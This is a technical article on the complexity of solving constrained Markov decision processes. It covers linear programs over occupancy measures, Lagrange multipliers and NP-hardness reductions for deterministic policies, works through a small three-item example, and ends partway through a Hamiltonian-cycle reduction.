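# How hard it is to solve constrained Markov decision processes with deterministic, anytime or probabilistic constraints

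## Constrained Markov decision processes and how their difficulty is measured

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step an agent observes the current state and picks an action, which together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a constrained MDP, actions also incur costs, and the agent must maximize its reward while keeping some measure of the accumulated cost within a budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that must find the fastest route between two cities without running out of fuel. The fuel burned on each road is the cost, and the capacity of the tank is the budget. The standard reference on the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as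 a single controller with several objectives, such as minimizing delays and maximizing throughput.

The difficulty of computing the best policy depends heavily on what has to stay within the budget and whether the agent may randomize. If only the average cost is limited and the agent may randomize, a linear program finds the best policy in polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-hard when the agent may not randomize, when every possible run has to stay within the budget, or when the limit applies to the probability of overspending.

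### The model

A finite-horizon constrained MDP consists of a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a number of steps $H$ (the horizon), a fixed initial state $s_1$ and a budget $B$, together with three tables for each step $h = 1, \dots, H$:

- the transition probabilities $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- the reward $r_h(s,a)$;
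- the cost $c_h(s,a)$.

One pass through all $H$ steps is a run. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward,

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

where the expectation covers both the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. A policy is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and $V^*$ denotes the highest value among feasible policies. Costs may be negative: in the driving example, a stop at a filling station has negative cost. A model may also have several kinds of cost, each with its own budget.

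In the discounted version, the process never ends, and a reward or cost that arrives $t$ steps from the start is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Most finite-horizon results carry over because, as Xu and Mannor (2011) explain in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, one can choose a finite horizon long enough to make the total contribution of later rewards and costs as small as one likes.

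Our running example has one state and three steps. At each step, the agent may take an item or skip it. Skipping gives no reward and incurs no cost.

| Step | Reward if taken | Cost if taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

The budget is $B = 4$. Without a constraint, the agent takes everything, for a value of 16 and a cost of 8, twice the budget.

### Four kinds of limit

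Write $c_h$ for the cost incurred at step $h$. The literature has four main ways of holding the costs to the budget.

| Constraint | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| Expected-cost | $\mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\right] \le B$ |
| Almost-sure | $\Pr^\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h \le B\right] = 1$ |
| Anytime | $\Pr^\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{t} c_h \le B \text{ for every } t \le H\right] = 1$ |
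| Chance | $\Pr^\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h > B\right] \le \delta$ |

Suppose the agent in the three-item example takes the first item with probability 1/2 and then repeats its first choice at the other two steps. Half the runs cost 8 and half cost nothing. The average cost is exactly 4, so the policy meets the expected-cost limit, and its value is 8. It breaks the almost-sure and anytime limits, and it meets the chance constraint only if $\delta$ is at least 1/2.

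An almost-sure constraint is a chance constraint with $\delta = 0$, and any policy that meets it also meets the expected-cost limit with the same $B$. The anytime constraint is at least as strict as the almost-sure one, and the two differ only when costs can be negative. For example, if using fuel is a positive cost and refuelling is a negative one, a trip's total can end within budget even though the car would have run out of fuel halfway. If no cost is negative, as in the three-item example, the running total never falls, so a run that ends within budget was within budget throughout.

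Definitions vary slightly between papers. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also defines anytime versions of the expected-cost and chance constraints, in which the same inequality must hold for the cost accumulated up to each step $t$. Xu and Mannor's chance constraint requires the total reward to reach a target $V$ with probability at least $\alpha$. Counting reward as negative cost gives the form in the table, with $B = -V$ and $\delta = 1 - \alpha$.

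### Policies and what they may depend on

A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation it distinguishes. A randomized policy fixes a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws from it. How many situations a policy distinguishes is a separate matter:

- a stationary policy depends on the current state only;
- a Markov policy depends on the state and the step number;
- a history-dependent policy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

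Some policies fall between the last two and base their actions on the state, the step and a single additional number, such as the cost accumulated so far. The state together with that number is called an augmented state. Memory of this kind is necessary under almost-sure and anytime constraints.

In the three-item example, the only stationary deterministic policies are to take every item or to skip every item. A deterministic Markov policy can choose separately at each step, so there are $2^3 = 8$ of them. A deterministic history-dependent policy specifies a choice for each of the $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ possible histories, so there are $2^7 = 128$ of them. Each still produces one of the same eight sequences of choices, because nothing random happens. The half-and-half policy above is randomized, and it is history-dependent because its later choices copy the first.

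When transitions are random, the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the horizon, so even writing down a history-dependent policy may take too long. The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls stationary deterministic policies the simplest class and the easiest to implement, but such policies are not necessarily easy to find.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

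Complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time against the length of its input. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) defines a problem as a general question with some parameters left open, an instance as that question with the parameters fixed, and the input length as the number of symbols needed to write the instance down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time, even on the worst instance of each length, stays below some polynomial in that length.

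The input for a constrained MDP consists of the tables and the budget, with all numbers rational so that a computer can read them exactly. If each step has its own tables, an input with horizon $H$ contains $H$ sets of them, so time polynomial in $H$ is polynomial in the input length. If every step uses the same tables and $H is written in binary, the input grows only with $\log H$. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* points out that an algorithm that takes time proportional to $H$ is then no longer polynomial.

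P is the class of yes/no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An optimization problem becomes a yes/no problem when we ask whether some feasible policy has value at least $V$. Under an expected-cost constraint, a deterministic Markov policy can serve as the proof, since it is short and one backward pass through the steps computes its value and cost. A history-dependent policy may be exponentially long, so the problem over history-dependent policies is not automatically in NP.

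A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe that they do, and in that case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Much of what follows rests on three NP-complete problems:

- **Knapsack.** Given $n$ items with values $v_i$ and weights $w_i$, a weight limit $W$ and a target $V$, is there a set of items $I$ with $\sum_{i \in I} w_i \le W$ and $\sum_{i \in I} v_i \ge V$?
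- **Partition.** Given positive integers $r_1, \dots, r_n$, is there a way to split them into two groups with the same sum?
- **Hamiltonian cycle.** Given a directed graph, is there a cycle that passes through every vertex exactly once before it returns to its start?

Choosing a fixed set of items in the three-item example is a knapsack problem with $W = 4$. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, showed that the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case of finding an optimal deterministic policy for a discounted constrained MDP.

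The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to give a reduction, a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for the new problem would then solve the known one in polynomial time too.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a particularly short reduction from Partition for a constraint on the variance of the total reward. Given the integers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of a Partition instance, it builds a process that stops at once with probability 1/2, for a total reward of zero. Otherwise the process passes through $n$ states in a row, and at the $i$-th state the agent chooses between a reward of $r_i$ and a reward of $-r_i$. A policy has zero variance only if every run ends with the same total reward. Half the runs end at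 zero, so the others must too, which means that the agent's plus and minus signs split the integers into two groups with equal sums. Conversely, any such split gives the agent a zero-variance policy. An algorithm that quickly decided whether any policy has zero variance would therefore solve Partition quickly.

### When only large numbers make a problem hard

Knapsack is NP-hard, but filling in a table solves it. For each number of items $i$ and each weight up to the limit $W$, the table records the best value obtainable from the first $i$ items within that weight. Each entry follows from earlier ones in a constant number of operations, so the total work for $n$ items is proportional to $nW$. With 50 items and a weight limit of a trillion, the table has 50 trillion entries, while the limit takes up only 40 binary digits of the input. The running time is therefore called pseudo-polynomial,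 meaning that it is polynomial in the size of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them. If the input gave its numbers in unary, with one stroke per unit, its length would grow in proportion to the numbers and the algorithm would count as polynomial.

An NP-hard problem with a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is weakly NP-hard. Knapsack and Partition are examples, and their hard instances need very large numbers. A strongly NP-hard problem remains NP-hard even when every number in the input is at most a polynomial in the input length, and it has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. Hamiltonian cycle is strongly NP-hard because it is NP-hard and its instances contain no large numbers. A weakly NP-hard problem may still be practical to solve if its budget is only a few thousand whole units.

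Mannor and Tsitsiklis found that the same variance problem can be weakly or strongly hard depending on what history the policy can use. The Partition argument applies to every class of policies they consider, and they give pseudo-polynomial algorithms for some of the richer classes. For Markov policies they proved strong NP-hardness by a reduction from 3-satisfiability (deciding whether some true/false assignment makes every clause in a list of three-part clauses true). The process picks a clause at random, the agent picks one part of it and receives $+1$ or $-1$, and the process moves to a state that stands for the variable in that part. There the agent again chooses $+1$ or $-1$, and the total must be zero. A Markov policy cannot depend on which clause was picked, so it must treat the variable the same way every time, which fixes the variable's truth value. An agent that remembered its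 first reward could always cancel it with the second, so this construction would be easy for it.

A hardness result therefore applies only to the class of policies for which it was proved. A larger class can never lower the best achievable value, but it can make the search easier or harder. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the clearest example. Their constraint limits the expected discounted future cost after every history that can occur. They proved that for stationary policies it is NP-hard to get within certain fixed margins of the optimum, even when small constraint violations are allowed. For history-dependent policies, however, a polynomial-time algorithm comes within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the best value and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen $\delta$. The algorithm computes action probabilities for whatever history arises instead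 of writing out the full policy.

Some hardness proofs cover many policy classes at once. Xu and Mannor's hardness result on the probability of reaching a reward target holds for Markov policies, policies that also track the accumulated reward, and history-dependent policies, whether randomized or not.

### Approximate solutions

If P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem both quickly and exactly. Garey and Johnson advise anyone facing such a problem to look at special cases, methods that are usually fast, or a relaxed version of the problem.

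A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) approximates the optimal value without relaxing the constraints. For any $\epsilon > 0$, it returns a feasible policy worth at least $V^* - \epsilon$ (the additive version) or at least $(1-\epsilon)V^*$ (the relative version, which makes sense when values are non-negative), in time polynomial in the input length and $1/\epsilon$. The requirement that the time be polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ excludes algorithms that take time $n^{1/\epsilon}$. Such an algorithm is polynomial for each fixed $\epsilon$, but going from 10% error to 1% raises the exponent from 10 to 100.

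Strong NP-hardness often rules out an FPTAS. Suppose that, when all input numbers are small, the optimal value is always a whole number below some polynomial $q$ in the input length. A relative FPTAS with $\epsilon = 1/q$ would then have an error of less than 1, so it would identify the exact optimum in polynomial time.

An FPTAS also has to return a feasible policy, and for some constraints finding any feasible policy at all is NP-hard. Researchers then relax the budget as well. In McMahan's (2025) definition, a policy is an $(\alpha, \beta)$-additive bicriteria approximation if

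$$V^\pi \ge V^* - \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad C^\pi \le B + \beta,$$

where $C^\pi$ is whatever measure of cost the constraint limits. The benchmark $V^*$ is still the best value among policies that respect the original budget, so a policy that overspends slightly may earn more than $V^*$. How much the extra room is worth depends on the units. In the three-item example every total cost is a whole number, so under an almost-sure constraint $\beta = 1/2$ changes nothing, while $\beta = 1$ also admits runs that cost 5.

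## Limits on expected cost: the linear program that solves them

Backward induction solves a finite-horizon MDP that has no budget. It finds the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. This works because the best action in a state does not depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere.

A limit on expected cost removes that independence. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right state, and each offers a costly but rewarding action. Whether the agent should take that action in the left state depends on how much cost its policy would incur in the right state, even though no run visits both. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, note that Bellman's principle of optimality, which backward induction relies on, may therefore fail. According to *On constrained Markov decision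 processes* (1996), when the limits apply to expected long-run frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate the principle.

Choosing the actions for all states and steps together, with a linear program, avoids this problem. A linear program maximizes a linear function of some variables subject to linear equations and inequalities.

### Occupancy measures

The value of a policy over $H$ steps is a polynomial of degree up to $H$ in its action probabilities $\pi_h(a \mid s)$, so using these probabilities as the variables, the obvious choice, does not give a linear program. For example, the chance of being in a particular state at step 3 is a sum of products of action probabilities from steps 1 and 2.

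A change of variables removes the products. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the collection of numbers

$$q_h(s,a) = \Pr{}^\pi[s_h = s,\ a_h = a],$$

one for each step, state and action. A pair $(s,a)$ comes up at most once at any given step, so $q_h(s,a)$ is also the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, which gives

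$$V^\pi = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a), \qquad C^\pi = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a),$$

where $C^\pi$ is the expected total cost. Both are linear in $q$.

Not every collection of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

$$\sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mathbb{1}[s = s_1], \qquad \sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad (h \ge 2).$$

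Every policy satisfies these flow-conservation equations, even one that depends on the whole history, because the current state and action alone determine the distribution of the next state.

Conversely, any non-negative solution $q$ of the equations comes from a Markov policy, which one recovers by normalizing:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)}.$$

This policy has occupancy measure $q$, by induction on $h$. If the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $\sum_b q_h(s,b)$, then it is in $s$ and takes action $a$ with probability $q_h(s,a)$. The flow equations then ensure that the state probabilities at step $h+1$ also match $q$. Where the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches the state at that step, so the policy can choose any action there.

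Under an expected-cost limit, an agent that may randomize gains nothing from remembering the past. For any history-dependent policy, some Markov policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same value and expected cost.

Randomization also makes the set of occupancy measures convex. If the agent chooses a policy before the first step, following $\pi$ with probability $p$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, its occupancy measure is $p\,q^\pi + (1-p)\,q^{\pi'}$. Its value and expected cost are averages with the same weights. Two deterministic policies, one under the budget and one over it, can therefore be mixed so that the expected cost is exactly $B$.

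### The linear program

The constrained problem is now

$$\max_{q \ge 0}\ \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow equations and} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le B.$$

Normalizing an optimal $q$ gives an optimal policy. If no policy meets the limit, the program has no solution, so solving it also decides whether the problem is feasible.

The three-item example has one state, so the flow equations say only that the probabilities of taking and skipping each item add up to 1. With $x_h$ for the probability of taking item $h$, the program becomes

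$$\max\ 7x_1 + 5x_2 + 4x_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 3x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 \le 4, \quad 0 \le x_h \le 1.$$

This is a knapsack problem in which the agent may take fractions of items, so it is best to take them in order of reward per unit of cost, highest first. That ratio is $7/3$ for item 1, 2 for item 3 and $5/3$ for item 2. Item 1 uses three of the four units, and the remaining unit covers half of item 3. The optimal policy therefore takes item 1, skips item 2 and takes item 3 with probability 1/2, for a value of $7 + 2 = 9$ at an expected cost of $3 + 1 = 4$. The half-and-half policy of the previous section had the same expected cost but a value of only 8.

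Half the runs of the optimal policy cost 5, which is over the budget. The program doesn't account for this, because an occupancy measure contains no information about how costs vary from run to run. An agent that tossed a separate coin for each item would have the same occupancy measure as the half-and-half policy, but it would incur the full cost of 8 in one run out of eight, while the half-and-half policy does so in one out of two. Limits on individual runs therefore require different variables.

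### Why the time is polynomial

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the program has $HSA$ variables, $HS$ flow equations, one budget constraint and a nonnegativity constraint on each variable. Its coefficients come directly from the MDP's tables. Each transition probability appears in at most one flow equation, so the program takes little more space to write than the MDP.

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs with rational coefficients in time polynomial in the number of digits needed to write them. The same bound applies to the constrained MDP, so a very large budget is not the obstacle here that it is for the knapsack table. The optimal probabilities are also short enough to write down, because some optimal $q$ solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients all come from the input.

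Polynomial time can still be slow. A process with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps gives a program with a million variables, and Efroni and colleagues expect the program to take too much computation for large state spaces. They study an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities as it goes. One of their algorithms plans over every transition table consistent with the data so far, which requires a variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state, or $HS^2A$ variables for $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. Another accounts for the uncertainty by adjusting the costs, which reduces the program to on the order of $HSA$ variables, but its error bound has a larger constant term that grows faster with the number of states and the horizon.

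### The discounted version

In the discounted model, the occupancy measure adds up all the steps, with later ones counting for less:

$$q(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr{}^\pi[s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

The flow equations become

$$\sum_a q(s,a) = \mathbb{1}[s = s_1] + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, q(s',a'),$$

and the reward and cost are again linear, with $r(s,a)$ and $c(s,a)$ as coefficients. There are now only $SA$ variables and $S$ flow equations. Some papers, including *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), multiply $q$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to 1. In that case the budget needs the same factor.

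Normalizing $q$ gives a stationary policy. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) states that randomized stationary policies produce every occupancy measure that history-dependent policies can, so the agent does not even need to know which step it is at.

That conclusion does not hold for rewards averaged over an infinite future. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* gives an algorithm for the average-reward problem, but in general its optimal policy has to change over time. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, give an infinite-horizon example in which no stationary policy is optimal. Their agent wants to reach one state while keeping the probability of ever entering another below a limit, and its optimal policy leaves the starting state with an overall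 probability of exactly 0.2. A stationary policy cannot do this, because it either never leaves or has a positive probability of leaving at each step and so eventually leaves for certain. An agent can achieve 0.2 by deciding once, at the start, whether to leave.

### Several limits, and limits at every step

A second kind of cost with its own budget adds one row to the program. A minimum on a second reward also adds one row, as does a limit on the probability of being in a given state at a given step, since that probability is a sum of occupancy variables. With $M$ such limits, the finite-horizon program has $HS + M$ rows, not counting the sign conditions, and can still be solved in polynomial time.

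The same is true of a limit on expected cost at every step, which requires

$$\sum_{h=1}^{t} \sum_{s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le B \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, H.$$

This replaces one budget row with $H$ rows. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) uses the term "instantaneous constraints" for limits that keep the expected cost within budget at all times. They are much weaker than the anytime constraint, because runs that have overspent by step $t$ can be offset by runs that have underspent.

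The budget may also differ from step to step. Suppose that in the three-item example the expected cost may not exceed 2 after the first step or 4 overall. The new row is $3x_1 \le 2$, so the agent can take item 1 with probability at most 2/3. It then has two units left, enough to take item 3 with certainty. The value drops from 9 to $7 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 4 = 8\tfrac{2}{3}$.

In *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015) instead compute a convex set of policies that satisfy the state constraints and project the best unconstrained policy onto it. The projected policy has a computable lower bound on its expected reward, a weaker guarantee than optimality.

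### How much randomization the optimum needs

The optimal policy in the example tosses a coin for only one item. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that every feasible discounted problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. A deterministic stationary policy uses one action in each of the $S$ states, so this policy uses at most $S + M$ in total. With a single budget, it randomizes in at most one state, between two actions.

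For finite models, the bound follows from the geometry of the linear program. The feasible set is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some vertex. A vertex has at most as many positive variables as the program has rows, not counting the sign conditions. If a point had more, one could shift its positive variables slightly in some direction or its opposite without changing the total in any row. The point would then lie midway between two other feasible points, so it could not be a vertex.

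The discounted program has $S$ flow equations and $M$ budget rows, so at most $S + M$ variables are positive at a vertex. Each state the policy reaches needs at least one positive variable, which leaves at most $M$ for additional actions. States the policy never reaches can be left out of the count along with their flow equations, and the policy can use any single action there. In a finite-horizon problem, the same argument applies to state-step pairs. The three-item example has three such pairs and one budget, and its solution has four positive variables: take item 1, skip item 2, take item 3 and skip item 3.

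With no budget rows, every vertex is a deterministic policy, so an agent without constraints never needs to randomize. Filar and Lasserre use the corresponding facts for long-run averages in *A non-standard branch and bound method for the Hamiltonian cycle problem*. They write the search for a Hamiltonian cycle as a linear program over the frequencies of a Markov decision process, with one equation added. That equation allows a vertex to use two actions in one state. The solution may then split its probability between two edges out of the same node, but a cycle must use exactly one, so solving the program once does not generally find a cycle.

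A stationary policy that randomizes in one state does so every time it visits that state, which may be infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore give a second form of optimal policy, which randomizes only up to some finite step and is deterministic and stationary from then on. Randomization adds at most $M$ actions in total over those early steps.

The agent can also do all its randomizing before it starts. Denardo and colleagues show that it can act optimally by picking one of at most $M+1$ deterministic stationary policies at random and then following it throughout. They also show how to order these policies so that each differs from the next in a single state. In the three-item example, the agent flips a fair coin to choose between "item 1 only" and "items 1 and 3", which differ only at step 3.

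The weights in such a mixture can differ from the action probabilities of the stationary policy it replaces. For example, if $\gamma = 1/2$ and the stationary policy leaves a state for good with probability 1/2 at each visit, Denardo and colleagues' formula gives an equivalent mixture that follows "always stay" with probability 1/3 and "leave at once" with probability 2/3. "Always stay" keeps the agent in the state for longer than the stationary policy does, so a weight below 1/2 produces the same expected discounted number of stays.

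### The price of the budget

Another way to handle the budget is to put a price on cost. For a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, define

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V^\pi - \lambda\,(C^\pi - B).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximizing $L$ over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward $r_h(s,a) - \lambda c_h(s,a)$, so backward induction solves it and some deterministic policy is optimal. A feasible policy has $C^\pi \le B$, so its $L$ is at least its value. The maximum of $L$ is therefore an upper bound on $V^*$ for every $\lambda$. By linear-programming duality, the lowest of these bounds equals $V^*$ whenever the problem is feasible.

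The lowest bound is itself the solution of a linear program, the dual of the one above:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\ W}\ W_1(s_1) + \lambda B \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_h(s) \ge r_h(s,a) - \lambda c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{h+1}(s')$$

for every $h$, $s$ and $a$, with $W_{H+1} = 0$. Here $W_h(s)$ is the most the agent can earn from state $s$ onward after paying for its costs at price $\lambda$. With several budgets, each has its own multiplier.

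Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) develops the general theory, starting with finite models. It characterizes the achievable occupancy measures, reduces the problem to a linear program, and then derives the dual using the Lagrangian and dynamic programming. The second part extends the results to infinite state and action spaces, where the primal and dual programs may have different optimal values. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives conditions under which the values are equal.

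In the three-item example the right price is $\lambda = 2$. Item 1 is then worth $7 - 2 \cdot 3 = 1$ after its cost, item 2 is worth $5 - 2 \cdot 3 = -1$, and item 3 is worth $4 - 2 \cdot 2 = 0$. The agent should take item 1 and skip item 2, but it gains nothing either way from item 3. The full list of deterministic choices shows the tie:

| Items taken | Cost | Value | Value − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
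| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| **1** | **3** | **7** | **1** |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| **1 and 3** | **5** | **11** | **1** |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| All | 8 | 16 | 0 |

The best entry in the last column is 1, so the upper bound is $1 + 2 \cdot 4 = 9$, which equals the value of the optimal policy. The multiplier is also the rate at which the optimal value rises with the budget. Between $B = 3$ and $B = 5$, each extra unit of budget lets the policy take another half of item 3, which adds 2 to the optimal value.

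Neither way of breaking the tie gives the optimum. Skipping item 3 earns 7 and leaves one unit of budget unspent, while taking it earns 11 but costs 5, which is over budget. Changing the price does not help, because the agent always skips item 3 when the price is slightly above 2 and always takes it when the price is slightly below 2. The optimal policy takes the item half the time, and the price alone does not determine that probability. It comes from the budget row of the original program.

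The tie matters for algorithms that search for the right multiplier by trial and error. Such an algorithm solves the MDP with the current multiplier, raises the multiplier if the resulting policy overspends, and lowers it if the policy underspends. In the example, with small enough changes to the multiplier, it ends up switching between the policy that costs 3 and the one that costs 5. Their average is optimal, but every second policy is over budget. Efroni and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when analyzing learning agents. For the algorithms that solve a linear program in each episode, they could bound the total overspending without subtracting any underspending. For the algorithms that adjust a multiplier, they could bound only the net total, in which underspending in one episode cancels overspending in another.

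## Forbidding randomization: why deterministic policies are NP-hard to find

The best policy in the three-item example tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take item 3. Many applications call for a deterministic policy, which uses no coin tosses. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and adds that deterministic policies help several agents coordinate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* considers a medical setting in which the states are health conditions and the actions are treatments. A randomized policy may be hard to explain to practitioners there, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, write that users rarely trust randomized decisions in safety-critical systems, though they call the point arguable and give no data of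 their own.

In the three-item example, forbidding randomization lowers the best achievable value from 9 to 7. In general, it also makes the best policy much harder to find.

### Whole items instead of fractions

Any knapsack instance with values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and weight limit $W$ can be written as a constrained MDP with one state and $n$ steps. At step $h$ the agent either takes item $h$, for a reward of $v_h$ and a cost of $w_h$, or skips it, for zero reward and zero cost. The budget is $B = W$.

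This process has no randomness, so a deterministic policy takes the same set of items $I$ in every run. Its value is $\sum_{i \in I} v_i$ and its expected cost is $\sum_{i \in I} w_i$. The best deterministic policy is therefore the best way to fill the knapsack, and an algorithm that found it in polynomial time would also solve Knapsack in polynomial time.

An agent that may randomize only has to solve the easy fractional version of this problem, as in the previous section. A deterministic agent must take each item whole or leave it. In the three-item example with $B = 4$, it can take at most one item, so it does best by taking item 1, which has a value of 7.

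Dropping the half item from the linear program's solution also gives item 1 alone, but dropping the fractional item does not always give the best set. If the budget is raised to 6, the linear program takes items 1 and 3 and a third of item 2, for a value of $12\tfrac{2}{3}$. Dropping the fraction leaves items 1 and 3, worth 11, but items 1 and 2 also fit the budget and are worth 12. To get the better set, the agent has to give up item 3, which the linear program took whole.

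The loss from determinism can also be much larger than in the example. If the budget is 4 and the only item has a value of 100 and a cost of 5, a randomizing agent takes the item with probability 4/5 and earns 80 on average, while a deterministic agent earns nothing.

The reduction covers every class of deterministic policies that can choose different actions at different steps. Memory does not help the agent, because the history contains only its own past choices, which a deterministic policy fixes in advance. A stationary policy cannot distinguish the steps of a one-state process, but replacing the single state with a chain of $n$ states, one for each item, gives it the same choices.

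Since Knapsack is only weakly NP-hard, this proof does not rule out a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. The standard dynamic program for Knapsack is such an algorithm for the one-state process.

### Two steps are enough

The one-state process needs as many steps as there are items, but *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) states that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the horizon is only 2. It cites a 2019 paper by Khonji, Jasour and Williams, whose theorem concerns a somewhat different problem. In that problem, the agent may be unable to observe the state directly, and the constraint limits the probability of failure instead of an expected cost. They prove that this problem is NP-hard at horizon 2 even if the agent sees the state and has only one action, which it may decline to take.

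The proof is also a reduction from Knapsack. It scales the weights to add up to 1 and allows a probability of failure equal to half the knapsack's capacity. The first action leads to a state that represents one of the items. Acting again in an item's state adds half that item's weight to the probability of failure.

The theorem also holds for expected costs because a failure ends the run in their model. A run can therefore fail at most once, so if a failure has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the expected cost equals the probability of failure.

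One can also prove the expected-cost version directly. At step 1 the agent has nothing to decide, and the process moves to one of $n$ states, each with probability $1/n$. In state $i$ the agent either takes item $i$, for a reward of $n v_i$ and a cost of $n w_i$, or skips it. If $I$ is the set of states in which a deterministic policy takes the item, its value and expected cost are

$$\sum_{i \in I} \frac{1}{n}\, n v_i = \sum_{i \in I} v_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in I} \frac{1}{n}\, n w_i = \sum_{i \in I} w_i.$$

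With $B = W$, the problem is Knapsack again. The three items of the running example become three states with rewards 21, 15 and 12 and costs 9, 9 and 6. The best deterministic policy takes only item 1, which gives a value of $21/3 = 7$ and an expected cost of $9/3 = 3$.

Each run of this process offers the agent at most one item, so the items share a budget only through the average cost, like the left and right states in the previous section. Under an almost-sure constraint, the agent could decide each state separately, taking the item whenever $n w_i \le B$. In the one-state process, the items share the budget within a single run.

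When the initial state is fixed, the shortest horizon at which the problem can be hard is two. With a single step, a deterministic agent only has to compare the rewards of the actions that satisfy the constraint.

### Hamiltonian cycles and stationary policies

The problem is hard for stationary deterministic policies in the discounted model, even when all the numbers are small. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which Feinberg connected to constrained MDPs in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*.

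Take a directed graph with $n$ nodes and no edges from a node to itself. Each node becomes a state, and each edge out of a node becomes an action that always leads to the node at the other end. The process starts at node 1.

A stationary deterministic policy selects one outgoing edge at each node, so it follows a fixed route. Because the graph is finite, the route eventually revisits a node and repeats from then on. It either returns to node 1 every $k$ steps or enters a loop that excludes node 1. A loop through node 1 has at most $n$ steps, and it has exactly $n$ only if it visits every node, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle.

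The discounted number of visits to node 1 reveals the length of the loop. A policy that returns every $k$ steps makes

$$1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^k}$$

discounted visits, and one that never returns makes 1. For $n = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ the possible numbers are as follows.

| Route from node 1 | Discounted visits |
|---|---|
| Returns every 2 steps | 5.263 |
| Returns every 3 steps | 3.690 |
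| Returns every 4 steps (Hamiltonian cycle) | 2.908 |
| Never returns | 1 |

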